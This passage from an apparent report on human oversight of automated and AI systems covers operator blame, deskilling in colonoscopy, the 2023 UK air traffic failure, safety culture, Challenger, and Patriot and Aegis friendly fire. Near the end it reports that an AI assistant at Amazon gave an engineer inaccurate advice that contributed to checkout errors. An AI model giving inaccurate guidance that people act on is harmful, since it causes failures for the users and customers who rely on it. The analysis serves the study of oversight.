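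The company can also estimate how well the arrangement works by multiplying coverage, detection and remediation, a simple measure suggested by Manheim and Homewood. If the operator examines 80 percent of recommendations properly, recognises 60 percent of the bad ones she examines and corrects 90 percent of those, she stops about 43 percent of bad recommendations. A head of operations seeing that figure would probably want tighter dose limits or a second sensor before relying on the operator's approval.

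### The moral crumple zone

A table of this kind puts the shift operator at risk of unfair blame, because her name appears beside every dose. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human, even if that person had little control over it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her account, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

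Elish develops the idea from accidents including Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In the Air France crash, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew lost control of an aircraft they rarely flew by hand at that height. The pilots made serious errors. But designers and airlines had built a system in which pilots mostly monitored the automation and then had to take over suddenly in the hardest situations, and public accounts gave less attention to that decision.

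The aftermath of the Tempe crash fits her argument. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 a grand jury charged the vehicle operator with negligent homicide; the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, received three years' probation. Experiments that Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2020 also support her argument. People blamed the human more than the automated system when the two shared control of a car and both made mistakes.

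The person in the crumple zone may really have done something wrong. The vehicle operator in Tempe, for instance, was watching television instead of the road. Blaming her does not require excusing Uber, since two parties can both be fully responsible for the same death. But Elish's complaint is mainly about who bears the consequences, and in Tempe only the operator faced criminal charges.

Personal responsibility may also make people more careful. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that participants in a flight simulation made fewer errors of automation bias if they were told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A company that removed all responsibility from its operators might therefore make them less vigilant. However, the participants were students who had the information they needed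 to find the errors. Accountability can't help an operator whose screen and test kit are both wrong, and fear of blame may discourage her from reporting that she nearly missed something.

Lawmakers can also move responsibility away from the person closest to the system. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a person in the driver's seat will generally be immune from prosecution for how an authorised car drives itself, and a company has to take responsibility instead. Article 26 of the EU AI Act likewise places its duties on the deployer, not on the individual overseer, but it doesn't stop an employer from disciplining the overseer or a prosecutor from charging her under another law.

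A more radical answer is to stop assigning people tasks they can't perform. Manheim and Homewood quote the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who write that humans "aren't a regulatory or design patch" for problems in the wider system. If an operator has four seconds to judge a recommendation that takes two minutes to check, the company should slow the system down, limit what it can do or not use it.

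The water company can apply this before anything goes wrong by testing each row of its table on an ordinary night shift. If the operator has no time to take a sample because a manager has given her a second plant to watch, that manager should be responsible for the doses she can't check. The company should record the manager's responsibility beside her name, so that anyone investigating why she approved a bad dose also finds out who decided how much time she had.

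## Keeping the ability to work without the AI

An operator with clear authority to switch off an AI system may still hesitate because nobody nearby can do the work without it. A usable fallback needs people who still have the skill, enough staff and equipment to keep up with demand, and enough time to change over before harm occurs. If one of these is missing, the other two may not help much. In 2023, British air traffic staff knew how to enter flight plans by hand, but could enter fewer than a tenth of the plans the software normally handled.

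### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The classic account of this problem, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), describes what happens to the operators of industrial plants when a computer takes over routine control. Designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. Operators therefore still handle the hardest cases but no longer get practice from the easy ones.

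An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. After years of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. When she has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so she needs more skill than usual and fewer distractions.

An operator's knowledge of the process also fades, because people most easily remember what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them manually, and that later operators would never acquire those skills. A hospital that gives radiologists AI from their first day of training could face the same difficulty, because they might never learn to work without it.

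An operator also needs to know what the process is doing now. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly must act on much less information. The automation may also have masked the fault by compensating for it until it no longer could. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

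### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of independent practice. The best-known evidence that AI causes it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious areas on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

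In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. From then on, the examination date determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, while the doctors got used to the software. The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4 percent of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

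One possible explanation is that the doctors had learned to wait for the software's markers. According to Rogelberg (2025), Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspected that over-reliance was part of the cause. In an earlier study by Troya and colleagues, people moved their eyes around the screen less when they used this kind of software.

The Polish study cannot show that AI caused the fall, because the researchers compared two periods rather than randomly assigning doctors to use AI or not. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, objects that the patients differed between the periods and that the article does not fully explain how the researchers selected them. The article also omits how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and a quicker inspection tends to find less. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation and general trends over time as possible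 explanations.

AI exposure was still associated with lower detection after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. The later patients were slightly younger, which would tend to reduce detection, but more of them were men, who have adenomas more often. The differences between the groups therefore would not all make deskilling look more likely. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed. These adenomas matter most for cancer, but they are rare enough that the study could have missed a real difference.

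A later Norwegian trial suggests the opposite. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. They recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that does not require a laboratory result.

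| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse in the last phase, after the AI was removed, than in the first, but the trial was too small to rule out a loss like the Polish one. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the two phases was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), without adjustment for differences between patients. At the lower end of that range, their detection rate would have fallen from about 28 to 23 percent. They also gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. The inexperienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

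The two studies also addressed different questions. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the last phase, whereas the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear some time after doctors stop using AI. If so, a hospital would be most vulnerable in the first days of an outage, when its doctors still have the habits they formed using AI.

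A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline in doctors' detection when they worked without AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this "a reassuring signal", but Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years for other reasons.

Because the evidence is so divided, a hospital has good reason to measure how its own doctors perform without AI. It would have to pool their results, because it would need about 800 unassisted colonoscopies in each period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. All 19 Polish doctors together performed roughly that many in three months.

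### What airline pilots forget

Airlines have faced this problem for longer. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues published an experiment in which airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was largely intact, even though many rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots seemed to retain these skills better if they stayed mentally engaged while the automation was flying.

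Bainbridge expected skill in operating the controls and skill in diagnosis and planning to both fade. Casner's results suggest that organisations should worry more about diagnosis and planning, at least among people who once learned to do both well. A grid operator who can still direct a switching action by telephone may have forgotten how to work out which action would relieve an overloaded line.

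A simulator test cannot fully reproduce the surprise of a real handover. The crew of Air France flight 447 had to fly the aircraft by hand while working out what had failed. Unlike Bainbridge's operators, who arrived early, they had no time to understand the situation before taking over. The autopilot was conventional automation, not AI, but an AI system that hands over control only when it cannot handle a situation would put its overseer in much the same position.

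### The UK air traffic failure of August 2023

Limited capacity and time caused most of the trouble when flight-planning software failed at NATS, which runs air traffic control over the United Kingdom. The software, which was also not AI, extracted the British part of each airline's flight plan and passed it to controllers, who had come to depend on it. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) reconstructs what happened.

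On the morning of 28 August 2023, the software received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. It looked for where the aircraft would leave British airspace and selected DVL, the code for Deauville in France. But in the airline's original plan, DVL meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the flight appeared to leave Britain before it arrived. The software disconnected itself to keep bad data away from controllers. The backup ran the same software on the same plan and also disconnected, and both had stopped within about 20 seconds.

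| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 8:32 | Automatic processing stops and staff begin entering data by hand |
| 9:06 | Engineers on site contact a system expert, who is on call at home |
| 10:12 | The expert and the duty manager agree that the expert should come in |
| 11:00 | Flight restrictions begin |
| 11:47 | The expert arrives |
| 12:32 | The stored flight data runs out |
| 12:39 | Engineers speak to the software's supplier |
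| 12:58 | The supplier tells them how to isolate the faulty message |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 18:03 | The last restrictions end |

At busy times the software processed about 800 plans an hour. Staff could enter about 60 an hour by hand, using seven terminals that NATS provided for correcting the few plans the software rejected. If airlines had kept filing 800 plans an hour, the backlog would have grown by 740 an hour, reaching 2,960 after four hours and nearly 4,400 by the time automatic processing resumed.

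The real backlog did not grow like this, because NATS restricted departures and used its manual capacity mainly to update flights already in the air. It limited traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11:00 and 30 an hour from 13:00. The fallback protected safety, and nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result of the failure. But the disruption affected more than 700,000 people and cost an estimated £75 million to £100 million.

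NATS had up to four hours of flight data stored when the software stopped, but such data gradually becomes wrong as aircraft change their routes, speeds and heights. NATS told the review panel that it would have to restrict flights after about two hours however much data it had stored, because staff could not enter the changes fast enough.

NATS estimated that processing 80 percent of the normal load by hand would take about 200 extra people for the busiest seven months of the year, at £10.75 million annually. On cost alone, this would pay for itself if it prevented one failure of this size every seven to nine years. But NATS also expected more typing errors, which could endanger flights, and a surge of changed plans during any disruption. The panel agreed that replacing the software with people was not justified and recommended that NATS look for cheaper ways to keep more flights moving.

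The delay in the repair seems easier to fix. NATS scheduled its system experts according to planned maintenance, so they were at home on a public holiday that airlines and airports described as one of the busiest days of the year. The expert who responded could not carry out a full restart remotely and took about an hour and a half to reach the site. The restart also failed, because the faulty plan was still at the front of the queue and shut the software down each time engineers reconnected it.

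The supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, estimated that it found the solution within 30 minutes of the engineers' call. Automatic processing resumed 1 hour and 48 minutes after the call. If the engineers had called at 9:06 and the repair had taken equally long, processing would have resumed at 10:54, just before the restrictions began. This estimate is optimistic, because the engineers had already ruled out several causes before they called. Even so, a rule to contact the supplier as soon as a first restart fails would cost far less than 200 extra staff.

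### Safe states and tested transfer of control

When the flight-planning software disconnected itself, it entered a safe state, a condition in which a system does no harm while people sort out the problem. A gas burner can close its valve and a train can usually brake to a stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. If a process has to keep running and can fail within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response. She thought engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide that response and a failure would be unacceptable. An operator can take over only if the process can wait several minutes, or if they have practised an immediate response so thoroughly that it gives them time to think.

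The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published two documents in 2024 that are relevant to these choices. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) explains that one of them, ISO/IEC TR 5469, covers AI in functions that affect safety. This includes the use of non-AI safety functions for equipment that an AI system controls. The conventional controller that blocks extreme chlorine doses at the water company is an example.

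A backup must not share the fault it is meant to protect against. NATS's backup had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, which protected against hardware failures, but it ran the same software as the main system and so gave no protection against a mistake in the code. A conventional safety device catches only dangers that an engineer can express as a fixed limit. It would stop a huge overdose of chlorine but not a dose that was slightly too low all night, so a water company would still need an operator to test the water.

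ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers the handover from an AI system to a person. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, it emphasises whether people can observe the system's state, how control passes to them, how the system reacts to uncertainty and how to verify all this. They conclude that infrastructure operators should accept more autonomy only if people can monitor and interrupt the system and take control in time. They would allow full automation, with other safeguards, for balancing a power grid within milliseconds, which people are too slow to do. They would require a person's approval before each high-consequence action when service is being restored after a failure.

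A company can test a handover by timing it. Suppose an AI system can keep a process steady for 10 minutes after it detects a fault. The operator needs 2 minutes to notice the alarm and reach the panel, 15 to understand the situation and 3 to act. She finishes 10 minutes too late, even if she does everything correctly. The company could extend the steady period, or display the state of the process continuously so that she has less to work out. It should time her again on an ordinary night shift.

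Engineers also need to repeat the test after each software update. In 2024 NATS discovered that the 2018 version of its flight-planning software would have set the faulty plan aside for staff and carried on processing the rest. The supplier rewrote much of the software in 2021 and left out the check that allowed this. NATS had not known about the check, so it had no reason to notice that it was missing. Suppliers may update AI models much more often than this.

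### Practising without the AI

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift. Many specialists now want something similar for AI. The Decoder reports that experts responded to the Polish colonoscopy study by calling for performance monitoring, training and regular practice without the software.

The Polish study gives a reason for caution about this advice. The centres switched the AI on and off by date, so the doctors already practised without it. Of the 1,382 colonoscopies counted after AI was introduced, 648 (47 percent) were unassisted. If AI caused the decline, doing almost half of the work unassisted did not prevent it. Practice may need to include feedback on what the doctor missed, which an ordinary day with the software switched off does not provide. None of these colonoscopy studies compared practice schedules, so they do not show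 how much unassisted work is enough.

Working without AI can also harm patients. In 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, in about 8 of every 100 unassisted colonoscopies, the doctor would find no adenoma when AI would have helped find one. The harm is probably smaller than this suggests because, as *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* explains, much of the additional detection involves very small adenomas. AI's true benefit could also be smaller than 8.1 points if doctors in the trials' comparison groups had grown used to AI and did worse without it than they once did, though Zhou considers this hard to establish without examining each trial.

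Radiologists and grid operators can practise with less risk by making a first judgement before they see the AI's answer, which may also help against automation bias. One evening a month, a TenneT operator could prepare a switching plan by hand, then compare it with the software's plans before anyone touches a switch. She would be practising the diagnosis and planning that Casner's pilots found difficult. This doesn't work where the AI and the person have to act together in real time, as in colonoscopy.

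Simulators let people rehearse emergencies that would be too dangerous to create. Bainbridge thought a basic simulator was enough to teach how a process behaves, but training fast and accurate reactions required a realistic and therefore expensive one. Trainers cannot simulate faults they have not foreseen, so she recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of a fixed response to each known failure. She also warned against making a live system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A trainer who removes the AI during a drill should therefore tell the operators afterwards that the failure was deliberate.

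Rotation, in which staff alternate between AI-assisted and manual work, keeps more people in practice than a small emergency team would. The NATS review indirectly supports rotation. Having system experts on site at all hours would have required 102 more engineers, at £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. NATS doubted that they would stay expert, because its engineers learn the systems by working on projects, and the extra staff would mostly be waiting for faults. The panel instead recommended extra cover during busy periods. Rotation avoids some of this waiting, but it needs enough spare staff to cover each post while people move, and it adds handovers where information can get lost.

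A drill in working without the AI should measure how quickly the team takes over, how much work it completes per hour and how many mistakes it makes. A hospital might find that its radiologists can read every scan without AI but take twice as long. During an outage, half of the scans would have to wait, so the hospital should decide in advance which ones.

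## Safety culture and production pressure

Staff who have practised working without an AI system still have to decide whether to switch it off, often while a queue of patients or trains builds up. They usually know what happened to the last person who switched it off, which can make them hesitate. Production pressure, the demand for more work in less time or at lower cost, gives them another reason to wait. Safety culture affects how much weight they give to that pressure.

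### From a doubt to a stopped system

Suppose the night operator at the water company sees an odd chlorine recommendation at 2 am. The company's culture can help or obstruct her at five points.

| Step | What helps | What gets in the way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She notices a doubt | Colleagues discuss the software's past mistakes, and she has time to check | Everyone calls the software reliable, and she has a second plant to watch |
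| She voices it | Others have raised doubts without ridicule | She would have to contradict a senior colleague or admit that she is confused |
| Somebody listens | A named manager has to answer her and can act | The manager wants proof that the software is wrong |
| She stops the system | The company agreed in advance when to stop | A missed target counts against her shift |
| She lives with the result | Her manager thanks her even if the stop was unnecessary | Her manager asks her to justify the cost |

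How a manager reacts to one stop affects how operators handle later warning signs. If a manager criticises an operator for an unnecessary stop, the whole shift will hear about it, and next month somebody else may explain away an odd reading. The written procedure still gives every operator the authority to stop the software, so an auditor who reads it would notice no change.

Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher who studies organisations, defines psychological safety as a team's shared belief that its members can ask questions, admit mistakes and disagree without suffering for it. In her 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturer, teams with more psychological safety were more likely to ask for help and discuss errors.

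Psychological safety mostly helps people voice doubts. Kroll and colleagues point out that permission to raise a concern does not prevent an accident, and that the organisation must also agree beforehand to treat certain concerns as decisive. For example, the water company could decide that the software is switched off whenever a hand test and the sensor differ by more than a fixed amount, so that the operator would not have to argue for it in the middle of the night.

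### Just culture

An organisation also needs a fair way to respond when an overseer makes a mistake. People will hide their errors if the organisation punishes every one, but if it excuses everything, careful staff will see colleagues take serious risks without consequences. In the 1990s, the British psychologist James Reason argued for a just culture, in which people know which behaviour is unacceptable and can report honest errors safely.

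A widely used version by David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer, separates three kinds of behaviour:

- **Human error.** The operator misreads the chlorine figure. Her manager supports her and looks at why the figure was easy to misread.
- **At-risk behaviour.** She skips the hand test because she no longer sees the danger, perhaps because everyone else skips it too. Her manager coaches her and removes whatever made skipping it attractive.
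- **Reckless behaviour.** She knows that the water may be unsafe and invents a test result. Discipline is appropriate.

Reason also recommended asking whether a colleague with the same training would probably have done the same thing in that situation (the substitution test). If so, punishing that person is unlikely to make the next person safer.

The boundary between the categories is not always clear. Sidney Dekker, a former airline pilot who writes about safety, argues that it matters who decides where the boundary lies. Managers usually decide after they know the outcome, and they may prefer to blame an operator's recklessness rather than their own failure to budget for enough staff. A company can reduce these problems by involving somebody from outside the operator's chain of command in the decision and by asking what the operator knew at the time.

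### The Challenger launch decision

At-risk behaviour can spread through an organisation until people stop seeing it as a risk. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept departures from a safety rule because nothing bad has happened yet. She developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew members.

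Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint, but cold made them slower to spring back into place. Engineers had known for years that gas sometimes damaged the rings, although the design allowed for no damage at all. They first found it after a flight in 1981. Vaughan describes a cycle that then repeated itself:

1. Engineers found damage and acknowledged it as a possible danger.
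2. They analysed it and concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety.
3. Managers formally accepted the risk.
4. The shuttle flew and returned safely, and similar damage no longer looked like a surprise.

On the evening before the launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, recommended waiting until the rings were at least 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature on the coldest earlier launch. After NASA managers challenged the recommendation, Thiokol's managers discussed it privately and withdrew it over their engineers' objections. The engineers later testified that they felt they had to prove the launch was unsafe, whereas reviews normally required them to prove it was safe.

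Their evidence could have been stronger. The presidential commission on the accident found that the discussion had covered only the temperatures of flights with damaged rings. Across all flights, 3 of the 20 warmer ones had damage, compared with all 4 of the coldest. An organisation that studies only the AI errors its staff caught could make a similar mistake, because it needs the uneventful cases to see which conditions make errors more likely.

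Vaughan argued that managers mostly followed the rules, and that years of schedule and budget pressure had shaped what looked reasonable to them. She rejected the popular explanation that they knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Kroll and colleagues put more emphasis on the few engineers who repeatedly warned of the danger and on the pressures at NASA and Thiokol that kept those warnings from stopping the launch. Replacing the managers might have been a sufficient remedy if they had knowingly gambled, but if Vaughan is right, well-meaning successors could make the same decision.

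### How checks on a reliable AI system can shrink

An AI system that is usually right makes this process more likely. Suppose the water company's operators start by testing a sample by hand whenever the software recommends an unusual dose. On a busy night one of them skips the test, and the water is fine. Other operators start skipping it too. A supervisor notices that the tests have found nothing for months and rewrites the procedure to require them only for very large changes in dose. At the annual review, managers see no recorded incidents and give each operator a second plant to watch.

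A hypothetical example shows why the record is misleading. Suppose the software makes a recommendation every 15 minutes, or 8,640 in 90 days, and 1 in 10,000 is dangerously wrong. Suppose also that the full check stops 80 percent of these errors and the shortened check stops 20 percent.

| | Full check | Shortened check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous doses expected to get through in 90 days | 0.17 | 0.69 |
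| Chance that none gets through in 90 days | 84% | 50% |
| Chance that none gets through in a year | About 50% | About 6% |

The shortened check lets through four times as many dangerous doses, yet the company still has an even chance of a perfect quarter. If managers wait for an accident before deciding that the check is too short, every operator's job will probably already include the second plant. Restoring the full check would then cost the company money it has already saved.

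Software developers already face this temptation. Fortune (2026) reports that some prefer to let AI agents carry out more decisions autonomously, in part to save time. Their checks may still be adequate, since a team may have good evidence that an agent is reliable at a particular task. The danger is that a team will treat the absence of accidents as that evidence. A company that wants to shorten a check could first insert errors deliberately and compare how many the current and shorter versions catch.

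### Kroll and colleagues on pressure, bad news and paperwork

Kroll and colleagues argue that the conditions behind past disasters are widespread in the technology industry. The first condition they discuss is poor risk perception. Organisations tend to multiply the small failure probabilities of individual parts, which makes the overall risk look low but ignores how the parts interact. Good intentions do not necessarily help. The developers of one American health-care model worried about bias but measured how ill patients were by the cost of their past care. Black patients had spent less on care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs.

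Incentives are the second problem, and Boeing's 737 MAX is the main example. Boeing added MCAS, conventional non-AI software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. According to Kroll and colleagues, business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities related to MCAS, and the company argued to regulators that a version on its KC-46 military tanker had already performed well. The MAX version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots. For example, the tanker's version compared two sensors, whereas the MAX version acted on one at a time. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

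The pilots were overseeing a system that many of them did not know existed. Production pressure at Boeing had therefore weakened the first step, noticing a doubt, in cockpits worldwide, regardless of the airlines' own cultures. A hospital that accepts an AI product mainly because it worked at another hospital relies on the same kind of argument as Boeing, and needs to ask how its own patients and equipment differ.

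Kroll and colleagues also describe permanent rush. At Chernobyl, managers delayed a safety test until late at night so that the plant could keep supplying power to factories trying to meet end-of-quarter production targets. The late shift did not recognise the hazardous condition that resulted. Silicon Valley Bank is their example of a company that did not want bad news. Its risk staff found that rising interest rates would endanger the bank, and responded by changing the assumptions in their model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later. Someone had reported the danger, so a survey that asked only whether staff felt able to speak up might have missed the problem.

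The organisation may respond to such failures by producing more documents. This can be symbolic compliance, which means adopting the visible signs of risk management without reducing the risk. For instance, a hospital could require a signature on every AI-assisted report and count the signatures as evidence of oversight, even if clinicians sign in batches. Kroll and colleagues think records can help people find out who decided what, but warn that a large volume of irrelevant documentation can be worse than none. They add that researchers have done little to test whether the many proposed forms of AI documentation improve safety.

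In experiments on teams, people assigned to play devil's advocate had limited effect when they did not believe their own objections or when others saw the objections as a formality. To be useful, an official critic needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision.

The sociologist Susan Silbey objects that engineers often treat culture like an operating system, as if it could be installed. A training day or a slogan about speaking up will probably achieve little if managers still promote the people who never delay anything.

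A more practical example is site reliability engineering, which large technology companies use to keep online services running. The company chooses a reliability target in advance. A target of 99.9 percent, for example, allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Engineers call this allowance the error budget, and once they have used it up, they can delay new features. Senior managers can usually overrule them, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review.

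Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that reliability engineering accepts some failure, whereas safety engineering tries to avoid defined losses entirely. A hospital should not set a budget for deaths, but it could set one for warning signs. For instance, if clinicians skipped the agreed check on more than 2 percent of scans in a month, the hospital would not extend the software to new patients until it knew why. This rule would give staff a reason to slow down without relying on anyone's courage.

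Kroll and colleagues chose cases that ended badly, so their analysis, like the Tempe investigation, shows how culture can defeat a safeguard but not how much a given improvement in culture would reduce the number of accidents.

### Patriot and Aegis

Comparing two organisations that use similar technology might get closer to an answer. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are both highly automated systems that can detect and shoot down aircraft and missiles. They predate today's machine learning, but their crews, like many AI overseers, supervise a system that is faster than they are.

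During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reports that the units mistook both aircraft for enemy missiles and that three people died. Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) gives an insider's account of how this happened. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led the Army's efforts to improve Patriot crews' vigilance after the shootdowns.

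Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator has to authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for defending against nuclear missiles, although Patriot works in crowded airspace where misidentification is much more likely. The Army originally advised crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews needed it because incoming missiles left too little time for operators to authorise each shot. There were anecdotal reports of near misses involving friendly aircraft, but no crew shot one down.

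Hawley writes that the Army came out of the war "very full of itself" about Patriot, and that self-congratulation led to complacency and then to unwarranted trust in the automatic mode. In 1992 he warned the people who developed the system and its training, but he says his warnings had no effect. This looks much like Vaughan's cycle. The Army set aside an earlier restriction for a good reason, the close calls had no visible consequences, and the exception became normal.

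After the Tornado shootdown, commanders kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that people could check a target before a launcher fired. During the second incident, radar interference made a false missile appear on the screens. The battalion's tactical director ordered crews to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the system was still in automatic mode, a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The tactical director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

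An Army board recommended a formal reprimand because the tactical director had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair because he thought the board had judged the evidence with hindsight. He also thought the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do and the command climate reinforced. By Reason's substitution test, another officer with the same training might well have given the same order.

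Crew behaviour was only part of the problem. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) covers an Army briefing that listed jammed communications, aircraft transponders that could not communicate with air-defence crews, and "atrophied" air-defence skills. Armed Forces Journal reports that the Army's air-defence chief worried about a lack of vigilance and unwarranted trust in automation. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making With the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes a desktop trainer that the Army later developed to familiarise less experienced crews with complex decisions.

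Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger who wrote the preface to Hawley's report, describes a different approach on Aegis ships in his book *Army of None* (2018). The captain and crew set detailed rules in advance for which threats the system may engage and how much it may do on its own. They test and rehearse these rules, and can block firing with a switch. Scharre presents the automation as a way to carry out the captain's intentions, with people remaining responsible for every shot, whereas Hawley describes Patriot crews who had learned to trust the system's decisions.

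The USS Vincennes is the strongest counterexample to the claim that the Navy's better training and command practice gave it a better record. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the Aegis cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Its crew believed that an Iranian fighter was descending towards them, although the Aegis system's data showed the aircraft climbing. The captain, rather than the automated system, made the decision to fire.

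The practices that Scharre describes date from decades after the Vincennes shootdown, and the Navy may have improved partly because of it. But in December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, so any claim that Aegis has avoided friendly fire is out of date. Both crew members survived.

*Machine Failing* offers a rival explanation for both the Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns, tracing them to decisions that procurement officials and contractors made years earlier, when the people who would operate the software had little say in its design. An earlier Patriot failure, in 1991, illustrates the argument. A timing error grew while a Patriot computer ran for a long time without a restart, and the system failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 soldiers. Specialists had written a correction for the error but did not prioritise it because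 they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long.

*Machine Failing* argues that the Army could not have prevented this by improving its own culture. That seems right for the crew, who could hardly have noticed an error nobody had explained to them. But regular contact between crews and contractors might have revealed how long the computers were running, so the case also supports including suppliers in the idea of safety culture.

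Training and command practice probably explain some of the difference between Patriot and Aegis, but nobody can say how much. Patriot's automatic mode gave crews few chances to influence an engagement, whereas Aegis could be adjusted in more detail. Ships and land batteries also face different traffic. Hawley counts 2 friendly aircraft among 11 Patriot engagements in 2003, a sample so small that it is consistent with a true friendly-fire rate anywhere from about 2 to 52 percent.

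### Amazon's outages in early 2026

Outages at Amazon's online shop in early 2026 illustrate how hard it is to establish what part AI played in a failure, although the shop is not a critical setting. On 2 March, customers saw incorrect delivery times at checkout. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, says that this caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and that Amazon's AI assistant, Q, was partly responsible. Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in a second outage on 5 March. According to the documents, somebody had deployed a change without using the formal approval process.

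The Financial Times also obtained internal material. Roytburg (2026) summarises its reporting in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, and The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* describes the new sign-off rule the newspaper reported. Amazon published a rebuttal.

| Question | Press reports | Amazon's account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did AI contribute? | An internal document blamed "GenAI-assisted changes" for some incidents, but somebody deleted the phrase before a meeting | Only one incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
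| What went wrong in that incident? | Q contributed to the checkout errors of 2 March | An engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki |
| Is there a new sign-off rule? | Junior and mid-level engineers need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes | There are no new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools |

The sign-off rule is therefore unconfirmed. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*, which also draws on internal documents, describes a broader measure covering about 335 of the most important retail systems. For 90 days, engineers who change these systems need additional approvals, more documentation and automated checks. NDTV reports that each change needs two reviewers. These rules could be consistent with Amazon's denial if they apply to every change,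 whether or not an engineer used AI.

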